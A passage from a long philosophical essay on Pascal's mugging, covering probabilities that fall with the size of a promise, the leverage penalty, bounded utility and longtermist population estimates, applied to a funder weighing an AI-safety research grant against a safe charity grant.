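The philosopher Peter Baumann replied in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) begins with "The Very Simple Game", in which you name a number, then your opponent names one, and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In another version, you name *n*, then your opponent names *m* and wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is the same game, because *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1 whenever *m* is greater than *n*. Pascal's *n* was 10 quadrillion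 and the mugger's *m* was 1,000 quadrillion.

*Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the mistake in terms of logic. The mugger relies on the claim that for every probability *P* there is a reward *X* large enough for *P* × *X* to exceed the price. This is true for any fixed *P* above zero, but *P* should depend on *X*. Pascal may assign a new probability to each reward the mugger names, so perhaps no reward will ever be large enough.

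The second player wins Baumann's game because the first player can't change the number. But Pascal can revise his odds when he hears the promise, since decision theory doesn't forbid it. If he has no reason to revise them, the order makes no difference. If the mugger had promised 1,000 quadrillion days at the start, and Pascal had still thought the chance was one in 10 quadrillion, the expected value would have favored paying. The mugger's timing obscures the important question of whether Pascal's probability should fall as the promise grows.

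### A probability that falls with the promise

Let *p*(*N*) be Pascal's probability that the mugger will deliver *N* happy days if he promises *N*. The wallet is worth one day, so the expected gain after paying for it is

*p*(*N*) × *N* − 1

Bostrom's Pascal uses the same probability for every *N*, and the result grows without limit. Suppose instead that *p*(*N*) is never more than *k*/*N*, where *k* is some fixed number. Then, before subtracting the price,

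*p*(*N*) × *N* ≤ (*k* ÷ *N*) × *N* = *k*

The *N* cancels out, so the expected gain never exceeds *k* days, whatever the mugger promises. If *k* is less than 1, Pascal keeps his wallet.

Pascal's first answer shows how this would work with money. A one-in-1,000 chance of 100 livres is worth a tenth of a livre. If Pascal lowers the probability in proportion to the promise, a promise of 20,000 livres has one chance in 200,000 and is also worth a tenth of a livre. A promise of a billion livres is worth no more, so he can refuse them all.

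In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the essayist Gwern considers what happens if the probability falls more slowly or more quickly than this. Suppose it falls with the square root of the promise, from one in 1,000 for a single day to one in a million for a million days. A promise of a million days then breaks even, and the mugger can win by offering more. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, bigger promises are worth less and less. Gwern thinks this has a drawback too, because someone who refuses to pay $20 for one large promise might pay a penny each for 2,000 smaller ones that add up to the same amount. But that would happen only if the victim treated the promises as unrelated. Since they all come from one man, the victim can ask how likely he is to keep all of them.

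The size of *k* also matters. In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a LessWrong post from 2010, one reader proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom" that puts an upper limit on probability multiplied by utility. Another pointed out that a limit equivalent to 20 happy years would still let a mugger take nearly everything a person owned, so the limit has to be lower than what the mugger demands. The proposed axiom allows a different limit for each state of knowledge, because if *p*(*N*) could never exceed *k*/*N* on any evidence, nothing could persuade Pascal that a sufficiently large benefit was real. Gwern adds that someone who starts with too high a *k* will lose some money but can lower it each time a mugger fails to return.

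### Why the probability should fall

The algebra shows what follows if the probability falls fast enough, but not whether it does. Baumann thought a promise of 1,000 units was less credible than a promise of 10. According to Gwern, Baumann gave little argument for this beyond calling a probability that doesn't depend on the amount "extremely implausible".

When the mugger promises money, it takes little argument to show that larger promises are less believable, because he has to own what he promises and large fortunes are rare. You might believe someone who offered to turn your $10 into $20, but you would be more doubtful if they offered $200. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* uses this comparison, but says there is probably no proof that a claim to do ten times as much must be at least ten times less likely.

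*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues against Baumann that magic differs from money because the mugger would use the same mechanism to deliver any amount. Pascal doubts that the mugger has the mechanism at all. His answer combines a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger has his powers with a one-in-ten chance that, if so, he will keep any promise he makes. Neither figure depends on *N*. If both are right, *p*(*N*) never falls below one in 10 quadrillion, and it exceeds *k*/*N* as soon as *N* is larger than *k* × 10<sup>16</sup>.

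One commenter answered with a card trick. Suppose you think there is one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise. If he then promises to do an easy card trick, you think he probably will, so your answer about promises in general doesn't apply to every particular promise. The post's author replied that an ordinary card trick needs no magic, and that one performed by real magic is as unlikely as ever. The reply seems right. The card trick shows that the probability of a particular promise can be higher than Pascal's general answer, but Pascal needs it to be lower. A man who would keep any promise would keep this one, so the probability can be lower only if hearing the promise makes Pascal trust the man less.

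*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* offers a more general argument. Let *f*(*N*) be the probability, before anyone asks for money, that giving some to a stranger would save exactly *N* people. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the probabilities for all values of *N* add up to at most 1. If *f*(*N*) never rises as *N* grows, then each of the first *N* probabilities is at least as large as *f*(*N*), and

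*N* × *f*(*N*) ≤ *f*(1) + *f*(2) + … + *f*(*N*) ≤ 1

So *f*(*N*) is at most 1/*N*, and for very large *N* it has to fall faster. A request for money can raise it, but only by a limited factor. If one stranger in 100 would make such a request, the request can make the claim at most 100 times more likely. If only one person in the world had ever thought of making one, the limit would be a few billion. These limits don't grow with the promise, so a large enough promise becomes worthless.

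The weak point is the assumption that *f*(*N*) never rises. Under the formal versions of Occam's razor that troubled Yudkowsky, 3↑↑↑↑3 is far more probable than most of the numbers just below it, which have unimaginably long descriptions. The inequality can therefore fail for the kind of number a mugger would choose. Gwern suspects that this advantage would disappear if we averaged over all the languages that could describe the number, but presents this as an intuition. The leverage penalty, which reduces a claim's starting probability in proportion to the number of people one person could affect if the claim were true, is another attempt to justify the assumption.

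### A more careful Pascal

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the scene with a Pascal who is harder to fool. When the mugger asks for the lowest probability Pascal would assign to any promise, Pascal points out that the mugger might promise a round square chocolate cake. The mugger agrees to promise only what is possible. Pascal still won't name a lowest probability, because the mugger could then make a promise less likely than that. But he will give odds for a particular reward once he has heard what it is.

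The mugger asks for a function instead. For each number of days *x*, how likely is he to deliver *x* days of bliss? Pascal suggests

1 ÷ (10<sup>6</sup> × (*x* + 1,000))

This gives about one chance in a billion for a single day. It meets the *k*/*N* condition with *k* equal to one millionth, so even the largest promise is worth less than a millionth of a day, or under a tenth of a second. To value the offer before hearing it, Pascal must also guess what the mugger will promise. He assigns probability 1/2 to one day, 1/4 to two days, 1/8 to three, and so on, which makes the whole offer worth about two billionths of a day.

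The mugger then introduces his Boss. If he was going to promise *x* days, she will have 2<sup>*x*</sup> other people silently promise the same. Long promises were unlikely under Pascal's guess, but the number of people making them now grows as fast as their probability shrinks. The terms in Pascal's sum approach a millionth of a day, and since there are infinitely many of them, the total is infinite. Pascal gives the story about the Boss one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but infinity divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinity.

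Pascal can make the total finite again by replacing *x* with 2<sup>*x*</sup> in his function. The mugger asks what reason he has for the new function, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and hints that the Boss may have further powers. Pascal now thinks he is trapped. If his probabilities have a lowest value, a large enough promise will outweigh it. If they fall only as fast as the reward grows, the Boss can turn the offer into something like the St Petersburg gamble. He could invent a new function whenever the offer changes, but then he would be choosing his beliefs to suit his decision. He could also refuse to give any probabilities, but then he could not explain why he gives them in other situations.

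The Boss's trick is less powerful than Pascal thinks, because she has raised the total on offer from *x* days to *x* × 2<sup>*x*</sup> days while he has kept the probability that went with *x*. If he applied the *k*/*N* condition to the total, his expected gain would stay below *k* however many people she recruited. Like Baumann, though, he still lacks a reason for his probability to fall that fast, other than keeping his wallet.

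### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan give their own answer through a stranger, who asks Pascal how he knows that the other people in the alley are on the mugger's side. One of them might be planning to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this any less likely than the mugger keeping his word. So the chance of a vast reward gives him as much reason to refuse as to pay, and he may as well keep his 10 livres.

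Hiller and Hasan adapt the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager. They think the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to one remote possibility while its opposite goes unnoticed. Once Pascal notices both, he can set both aside. But he still has to count a small risk that has no matching opposite. For example, he should count the slight harm to the climate from an unnecessary drive, because the drive is more likely to make things worse than better. And if the mugger might knock him out, he should step back, because that makes an attack less likely to succeed and standing still has no corresponding advantage.

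But finite rewards cancel out only if the two possibilities match almost perfectly, as Yudkowsky had pointed out sixteen years earlier. Suppose Pascal gives about one chance in 10 quadrillion to a reward of 1,000 quadrillion days if he pays, and about the same chance to an equal reward if he refuses. If the first probability is 1% higher than the second, paying gains him one day in expectation, which is what the wallet is worth to him. If the mugger raises the reward to 10<sup>30</sup> days, a difference of one part in 100 trillion is enough.

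There are also ordinary reasons to expect refusing to be more dangerous than paying. When one of Yudkowsky's readers asked why this should be so, another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A mugger who had kept several small promises would be more believable than a silent figure in the shadows.

Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's request may be evidence against his claim, since someone who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would hardly need 10 livres. Suppose one ordinary stranger in 1,000 would make such a request, but only one magician in a million would. The request then makes it about 1,000 times less likely that the man is a magician. If this leaves a reward for paying less likely than a reward for refusing, the mugger can't improve his case by raising his offer, because a larger reward gives more weight to that difference in probability.

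But this argument doesn't make the two sides equal either. It gives Pascal a reason to lean towards refusing, and someone else may notice a reason to lean the other way. Lacking a reason to think one side is heavier doesn't give him a reason to think they balance. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the totals did favour paying, Pascal should perhaps pay. Their reply explains why the mugger's sums are incomplete, but it cannot guarantee that the complete sums would favour refusing.

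The cancellation reply does not undermine the case for the research grant. If the funder pays for work on a test that detects hidden aims, the researchers have a 5% chance of producing one, and there is no equal chance that refusing to pay would cause such a test to appear. A working test might do some harm, perhaps by making developers overconfident, but the funder can estimate that harm and subtract it from the expected benefit.

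### A stake the applicant did not choose

The number of people an AI catastrophe would kill doesn't depend on whether these researchers apply for $1 million. If the funder hesitates at a 5% chance of success, the researchers can't respond by raising the number of lives at stake, because that number is limited by the world's population, which other people can check. Other people can also argue about how likely a catastrophe is without relying on the proposal.

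The funder also should not lower the estimated chance of success as the stake rises. Whether the test can distinguish the two sets of models is a technical question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether a catastrophe would kill a million people or a billion. Applying the *k*/*N* condition here would be a mistake, because the funder would then rate a test less likely to work simply because more people needed it. The condition suits the mugger because he has to produce the reward himself, so when he promises more, he is claiming he can do more.

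This also means naming the stake last isn't always a trick. Suppose you tell a bookmaker that a horse has a 1% chance of winning, and she offers you odds of 200 to 1. She has named the prize after hearing your probability, but that doesn't lower the horse's chance of winning. The bet is a good one as long as she can pay and doesn't know something about the horse that you don't.

Some bets also seem Pascalian even though their stakes are fixed in advance. A donor could work out the stake in Wilkinson's positronium research without speaking to anyone who wanted money, but funding the research for one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of success would still seem absurd.

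Mistakes in estimating the odds are easier to correct when the stake is fixed beforehand. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) writes a sequel in which Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him about a gang of muggers who ask for people's odds and then offer enough to beat them. Arnauld advises Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates. Even if Pascal is as likely to put a probability ten times too high as ten times too low, his estimates will be too high on average. If the true probability is 10<sup>-15</sup>, for example, estimates of 10<sup>-16</sup>, 10<sup>-15</sup> and 10<sup>-14</sup> average nearly four times that. In one of Russell's models, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10<sup>-12</sup> by 225. He can then refuse an offer that seems to be worth 100 times its price, but the next mugger can make one that seems to be worth 1,000 times its price.

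The correction can also work in the mugger's favour. If Pascal's estimate is surprisingly low, it is probably an underestimate, so under the same model he should raise it. As a result, he resolves to pay the muggers who look especially dishonest.

Russell contrasts this with people who are "simply doing their level best to estimate" how much good they can do. They may choose between bed nets and a speculative project, and they too may overestimate small probabilities. But when they lower an estimate, nobody raises the stake to compensate.

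### What the applicant can inflate

An applicant can still exaggerate the chance of success. In the earlier example, success would prevent 20,000 deaths and the safe grant would prevent 500, so the project needs a 2.5% chance of success to match the grant. Suppose the true chance is 2%, but the researchers persuade the funder that it is 5%. The funder then expects the project to prevent 1,000 deaths instead of 400, chooses it over the safe grant, and saves 100 fewer people on average. The researchers need only be a little too optimistic to cause this mistake, whereas a mugger needs Pascal to take an astronomical promise seriously.

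Applicants can exaggerate the link between the result and the benefit even more easily. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, preventing 20,000 deaths in expectation means reducing its probability by one in 400,000. An applicant who claimed a reduction of one in 4,000 would make the grant look 100 times better. Both figures sound modest, and a reviewer might struggle to tell which was more realistic. An outside group can check whether the test works on its prepared models, but it can't check in the same way how much a working test would reduce the risk.

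Researchers have an obvious motive to exaggerate, because they want the money. But their request is much less suspicious than the mugger's. A mugger who really had magic powers wouldn't need Pascal's wallet. Good and bad researchers both need salaries and computers, so asking for a grant is almost no evidence of whether their work is good.

A funder would learn more from a costly demonstration. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* favors paying a mugger who has just done something that must have cost him more than the five dollars he wants, because he can't be lying for the sake of the money. Few applicants could spend more than $1 million to win a grant of that size, but they can run a small pilot study whose results the funder can examine.

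A whole field has more influence over the stake than a single applicant does. People who study a catastrophe often help estimate how likely it is, and a higher estimate may bring more money to their field. They could also count future generations among the people at risk, which would raise the stake enormously without changing the project. A funder that wants the protection of a fixed stake has to decide for itself which lives to count and seek risk estimates from people who won't benefit from the grant.

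Once those figures are settled, an applicant can exaggerate only so far, because the chance of success can't exceed 100% and a test can't remove more risk than there is. The mugger has no such limit, so he can always make an offer large enough to outweigh the odds Pascal gives him. The funder can still make an expensive mistake, but it can look for it in the applicant's estimates of the chance of success and of how much risk the test would remove.

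## Whether the payoff has a ceiling

A ceiling on the payoff stops a mugger from making up for long odds by promising more. It is also needed when there is no mugger, because without it the sum used to calculate expected value has no answer. If the ceiling is high enough, though, tiny chances can still dominate the result.

### Short descriptions of very large numbers

Under the formal versions of Occam's razor that troubled Yudkowsky, a hypothesis that takes *K* bits to state starts with a probability of about 2<sup>-*K*</sup>. At 20 bits, that is one in 1,048,576. Ordinary evidence can overcome a starting probability this low. If you toss a coin 20 times and write down the results, you will believe that sequence occurred, even though it was just as improbable beforehand.

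In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) applies the rule to two promises. In the first, the mugger offers to save a googol lives, or 10<sup>100</sup>. Since 2<sup>-332</sup> is about 10<sup>-100</sup>, the offer is worth less than one life in expectation if the mugger's story takes more than 332 bits to state. That is only about 42 characters of computer text. A full account of the story would surely be longer, because it would have to include the laws of the mugger's home universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer.

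The mugger then offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol). For its low probability to offset this payoff, the story would have to be more than a googol bits long. A googol is 10<sup>100</sup>, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But the new story is hardly longer than the old one, because only the number has changed. Its probability might be a thousand times lower, while the payoff has grown by a factor with about a googol digits.

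The complexity penalty is a single exponential, so a payoff built by exponentiating twice can grow faster than the penalty. Yudkowsky thinks that numbers around 10<sup>80</sup> don't cause this problem, because 266 bits are enough to offset them. He says the same of Bostrom's version, where the mugger offers 10<sup>18</sup> happy days. Yudkowsky would give a stranger less than one chance in 10<sup>18</sup> of having magical powers, so he could refuse without any new theory. He also complains that people now apply "Pascal's mugging" to any high-stakes charitable appeal, whatever its odds, and he regrets inventing the term.

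### Sums with no answer

The mugger's story is one of infinitely many hypotheses. An ideal reasoner would find an action's expected value by multiplying its value under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability, then adding the results. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one hypothesis of each length *K*, with probability 2<sup>-*K*</sup>. If the payoff is 1.5<sup>*K*</sup> lives, the terms are 0.75, 0.5625, 0.42 and so on, and they add up to 3. If the payoff is 3<sup>*K*</sup> lives, the terms are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Short programs can specify payoffs that grow much faster than 3<sup>*K*</sup>.

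The same weights work well for predicting events. A prediction is a probability between 0 and 1, so longer hypotheses contribute less and less. When values with no upper limit replace predictions, no action has an expected value, including paying the mugger and refusing him, so the reasoner has no way to rank the options.

A theorem in Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that this doesn't depend on the exact form of the 2<sup>-*K*</sup> rule. The theorem concerns an agent in an unknown environment that takes a whole number as input and returns another as output. The agent has tried a finite number of inputs and gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. These probabilities can shrink very fast, provided that some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each. The agent's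 utility depends on the output and is unbounded, in the sense that its absolute value is always at least as great as some computable quantity that grows without limit. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of trying any new input is then undefined.

The proof uses a sequence that grows too fast for any program to calculate. If all programs are listed in order, *B*(*n*) is the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives for the new input. *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Because a program can calculate a lower bound for each probability *p*, it can also calculate an upper bound for 1 ÷ *p*. There are therefore infinitely many hypotheses under which the utility is at least 1 ÷ *p* in size, and each adds a term of size 1 or more to the sum, so the sum never converges.

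Under these assumptions, a computable utility function gives well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) reaches a similar result for an agent that acts repeatedly, though he concedes that one of his assumptions may not be plausible.

An agent with a well-defined utility function may still have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and requires its utility function to be continuous. Without continuity, the agent might need to take some action eventually but always do better by waiting one more step.

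Under de Blanc's theorem, a general theory can avoid Pascal's mugging only if the probabilities fall faster than any computable function or there is a limit to how much an outcome can matter. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real funders, because none of them considers every computable world.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested why probabilities might fall that fast. In a universe with a vast number of people, very few can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others. A claim that you are one of those few should therefore start with a very low probability. The leverage penalty is based on this reasoning.

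Yudkowsky makes it precise by counting. Call someone responsible for an event if it depends on no more than ten people's decisions, including theirs. Then at most ten people can be responsible for any one event. If, in the same way, at most ten events can settle a person's fate, a randomly chosen person has at most a 100 ÷ *N* chance of being responsible for the fate of *N* people. Combined with the penalty for complexity, this means a hypothesis of *K* bits can add no more to the expected number of lives saved than

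2<sup>-*K*</sup> × (100 ÷ *N*) × *N* = 100 × 2<sup>-*K*</sup>

The *N* cancels out, as it did when Pascal's probability fell in proportion to the promise. This time the probability falls for a reason unrelated to Pascal's wish to keep his wallet. Longer hypotheses also contribute less and less, so the sum converges.

Both penalties are necessary. If the leverage penalty were the only one, and the chance of saving *N* people were exactly 1 ÷ *N*, paying $5 for a promise to save 3↑↑↑3 people would save one life in expectation, which is a bargain. The possibilities of saving *N* people, *N* + 1 people, *N* + 2 people and so on would also each add one expected life, so the sum would again be infinite.

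Yudkowsky shows that the leverage penalty still allows a real chance to affect the far future. Suppose the future could hold 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, and that it depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the starting probability of being in their position at about 10<sup>-68</sup>. Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he thinks we get that much by looking around a room. If the world is as it appears, only about 10<sup>11</sup> of the 10<sup>80</sup> centuries contain experiences like ours. Once you believe that you live on Earth at this time, you need little more evidence to believe you are one of the few people working to prevent a catastrophe. But no experience could be distinctive enough to show that you hold the fate of 3↑↑↑3 people, because far more people would hallucinate being in that position than would really be in it.

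Yudkowsky has doubts about the proposal. He asks what kind of reality would make these probabilities correct, and can only suggest a multiverse in which simpler universes are more real and each universe's share of reality is divided among its inhabitants. He also worries about how such extreme probabilities respond to evidence, and calls the whole problem "wide-open".

The penalty also misses some cases, because it applies only to people in unusual positions. If 3↑↑↑3 people reason exactly alike and face the same decision, none of them is in an unusual position, so the penalty doesn't apply. But if each of them should choose as though choosing for all, the stakes are as large as before.

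### Limiting how much outcomes can matter

The other way out is to deny that value can increase without limit. If no outcome is worth more than some maximum *M*, a chance *p* of any reward is worth at most *p* × *M*. Suppose Pascal thought no reward could be worth more than a trillion happy days. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best offer would be worth a ten-thousandth of a day, or about nine seconds, and Pascal could keep his wallet. But the maximum has to be low enough. If Pascal set it at 10<sup>18</sup> days and valued every day equally up to that point, he would still accept the offer in Bostrom's dialogue.

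Many people's preferences do seem to have such a limit. Suppose they could choose between a guaranteed future of 10<sup>100</sup> happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10<sup>102</sup> happy people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Few would gamble, although the gamble has ten times the expected population. A 10% chance is not tiny, so they must have some reason for refusing other than a low probability of winning.

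There is also a formal argument for a limit. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, shows that unlimited value leads to contradictions, which are worse if outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of saving 3 lives, a 1/4 chance of costing 9, a 1/8 chance of saving 27, a 1/16 chance of costing 81, and so on. The terms of its expected value are

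3/2 − 9/4 + 27/8 − 81/16 + …

The same gamble can look terrible or excellent depending on how we group its terms. If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is negative. If we instead leave the first term on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the first term and every pair are positive.

Christiano considers giving up unlimited value by far the easiest solution. But he points out that this is a claim about what we care about, and someone who does care without limit can't decide to stop. He thinks such a person's best option may be to stop basing decisions on probabilities altogether, which is a major sacrifice.

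A limit on how good outcomes can be also has drawbacks. For anyone who maximises expected value, it is the same as being timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, and it can lead to strange choices even when the odds are moderate. Suppose that 10<sup>10</sup> extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the maximum. You can choose between two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives you 10<sup>10</sup> happy years and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10<sup>80</sup> happy years and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. The years beyond the first 10<sup>10</sup> are worth almost nothing to you, so you might choose the first bet to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery.

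With a limit on value, a long shot can even be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe that life has been good for a very long time, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. If the records are accurate, the world is already near its maximum value, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. If they are false, there is still plenty of room for improvement. It may therefore be better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records are false. Beckstead and Thomas also find it hard to believe that there is a limit to how bad things can get, since an extra year of suffering seems no less bad when there has already been a lot of suffering.

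### Eight billion people

The funder's payoff can have a ceiling even if the funder regards the last death as just as bad as the first. The total stops at about 8 billion deaths, because that is how many people are alive.

The ceiling also sets a minimum for the odds. To match the safe grant's 500 prevented deaths, a project that might save everyone alive has to reduce the probability of their deaths by at least 500 in 8 billion, or one in 16 million. The project to detect hidden aims meets this minimum, since its expected benefit amounts to reducing the chance of everyone's death by one in 8 million.

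A limit on the number of people caps the total payoff only if each person's gain is also limited. Bostrom's mugger made his offer to just one person, but he promised that person far more happy days than have passed since the universe began. A project that prevents a catastrophe gives each person it saves a few more decades of life, so its payoff is limited both in the number of people and in how much each of them gains.

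Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, base their case for preventing catastrophes on people alive now. They think a common longtermist argument, which appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, "overshoots" because it supports not only more spending on prevention but also extreme sacrifices by people today for minuscule reductions in risk. They add that a democratic government can't base its policy on the idea that failing to bring future generations into existence would be an enormous moral loss, because many people don't accept it.

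Shulman and Thornley base their own argument on cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to other safety spending. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate at least a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next 100 years, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that governments should do much more about these risks even if future generations don't matter.

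The calculation is only as reliable as its risk estimates, and Shulman and Thornley call the one for AI the most speculative. But even if the combined risk were 100 times lower, an American would still have a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the decade, which is far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. Their approach gives little support to refuges designed to help civilisation recover, because these would do little for people alive today. They think governments should fund such refuges when citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

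The choice of ceiling can change a conclusion completely. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that computers built throughout the reachable universe could support at least 10<sup>54</sup> years of human-like experience, or about 10<sup>52</sup> lives of a century each. Suppose a project has one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of preventing human extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, its expected value is

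10<sup>-20</sup> × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 8 × 10<sup>-11</sup> lives

At the safe grant's price of $2,000 per death prevented, that is worth less than a millionth of a dollar. If extinction would also prevent 10<sup>52</sup> future lives, the expected value is

10<sup>-20</sup> × 10<sup>52</sup> = 10<sup>32</sup> lives

The project would then be worth far more than saving everyone alive. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>42</sup> would be too, which shows how much the longtermist argument can overstate the value of an action.

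### A mugging without magic

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, builds a mugging on a large future population. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer and warns that humanity will die out if he refuses. The stranger hands him published research on the long-term future, which the descendant checks online. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, that leaves room for 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) future lives.

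The stranger then explains that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that would kill everyone. Pascal gives this a one in a billion chance of being true. The stranger adds that the only people close to a vaccine own the brewery that makes Pascal's beer, and that they are £2 short on their electricity bill. Pascal gives this a one in a million chance if the first part is true. Multiplying the two gives a one in a quadrillion (1 in 10<sup>15</sup>) chance of saving 10 quadrillion lives, so a pint is worth ten lives in expectation.

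Pascal objects that humanity might escape the plague and die out later anyway. He thinks this is 99% likely, which cuts the value of the pint to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, that is still about 2,000 days. The stranger miscalculates it as 200, and Pascal buys the pint.

The stranger didn't invent the stake or raise it after hearing Pascal's odds, so in those respects his offer is more like a grant application than the original mugging was. But the research supports only the size of the stake, and he made up everything that connects it to the beer. If Pascal also capped the payoff by counting only people now alive, the pint would save 8 millionths of a life in expectation, worth less than two cents at the safe grant's price, and he could refuse.

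The stranger's second warning doesn't depend on anyone believing him. Pascal will now "be mugged, as it were, by the future of humanity itself", because everything he does might slightly change the chance of extinction. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader a little more impulsive. He wants to treat these possibilities as cancelling out, but with 10 quadrillion lives at stake, even a tiny imbalance would outweigh the price of his groceries. He therefore still can't decide sensibly where to shop, even though nobody is trying to deceive him.

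### Is the size of the future a limit?

One answer is that physics limits the future population, just as the number of people alive limits how many a catastrophe can kill. The matter and energy within reach are finite, and no applicant can add to them. Newberry (2021) estimates in *How many lives does the future hold?* that there will be about 10<sup>30</sup> future lives in expectation, counting digital minds and settlement of other galaxies. Even if we are extremely pessimistic about these possibilities, he thinks the figure is still about 10<sup>28</sup>. He accepts that nobody knows the true number, but argues that we can investigate it rationally like other unknowns.

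A fixed limit on the payoff is useful even when it is enormous, because a mugger can't then beat every alternative by naming a larger future. If the beer and a research grant might both save the same future, Pascal only has to compare their chances of doing so. Suppose the funder's $1 million reduces the chance of extinction by one in 8 million, and every pound contributes equally. Then £2 given to the project would do about 300 times as much to prevent extinction as £2 spent on the stranger's pint. Yudkowsky similarly writes that, for stakes no larger than the known universe, we should expect to find opportunities with reasonable odds and needn't chase tiny probabilities. This reply doesn't help Pascal choose a shop, though, since he has to buy his groceries somewhere.

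The other answer is that people can raise these estimates almost at will by changing their assumptions. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) starts with a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century, and gets 10<sup>14</sup> future people in expectation. The paper calls this estimate conservative because it leaves out "many opportunities for further inflation", most importantly the settlement of other solar systems. Adding space travel and digital minds raises the number by many orders of magnitude. Some of these estimates are averages over many possible futures, while others describe only a future that goes well.

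| Who counts | Lives at stake | Value of a 10<sup>-20</sup> chance of saving them | Smallest chance worth as much as preventing 500 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>-11</sup> lives | 6 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
| Future people, cautious estimate (Greaves and colleagues) | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> lives | 5 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |
| Future people on Earth (Balfour) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> lives | 5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> |
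| Future people including digital minds (Newberry) | 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>10</sup> lives | 5 × 10<sup>-28</sup> |
| Digital minds across the reachable universe (Bostrom) | 10<sup>52</sup> | 10<sup>32</sup> lives | 5 × 10<sup>-50</sup> |

Critics also dispute the value that longtermists place on these futures. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that the leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are much too high.

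Known physics limits the payoff only for someone who is certain that it is correct. Suppose you give one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> to an undiscovered law of nature that would let our descendants create 10<sup>100</sup> lives. That possibility alone adds 10<sup>70</sup> lives to the expected size of the future, far more than Bostrom's estimate. You can then imagine a still less likely law that allows a googolplex lives, which brings back the sum that has no answer. Wilkinson's positronium research relies on a remote possibility of this kind. The known universe therefore caps estimates that assume current physics, but it doesn't replace a leverage penalty or a limit on value in a complete theory.

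It matters more to a funder whether a project is worth funding only if future people count. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids could halve a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction this century. With 100 trillion future people at stake, the system saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it saves 4,000 lives at $5 million each, which is 2,500 times the price of the safe grant. The case for spending charitable money on the system therefore depends on future people, and a funder who doubts the estimates of how many there will be has good reason to choose the safe grant. The project to detect hidden aims looks twice as good as the safe grant even counting only people now alive, if the funder's estimates of its success and effect are right.

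## What the probability rests on

The funder's 5% and Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion are both guesses. The funder's staff might be off by a factor of five or ten, but Pascal could be off by a factor of a trillion without knowing it.

### Odds with something behind them

The moral philosopher Richard Chappell proposed using this difference to decide which bets are Pascalian. In a reply to Lewis, he agreed that nobody need worry about muggings at odds of one in a million or better. But he thought far smaller odds could also be acceptable if there was good enough evidence for them.

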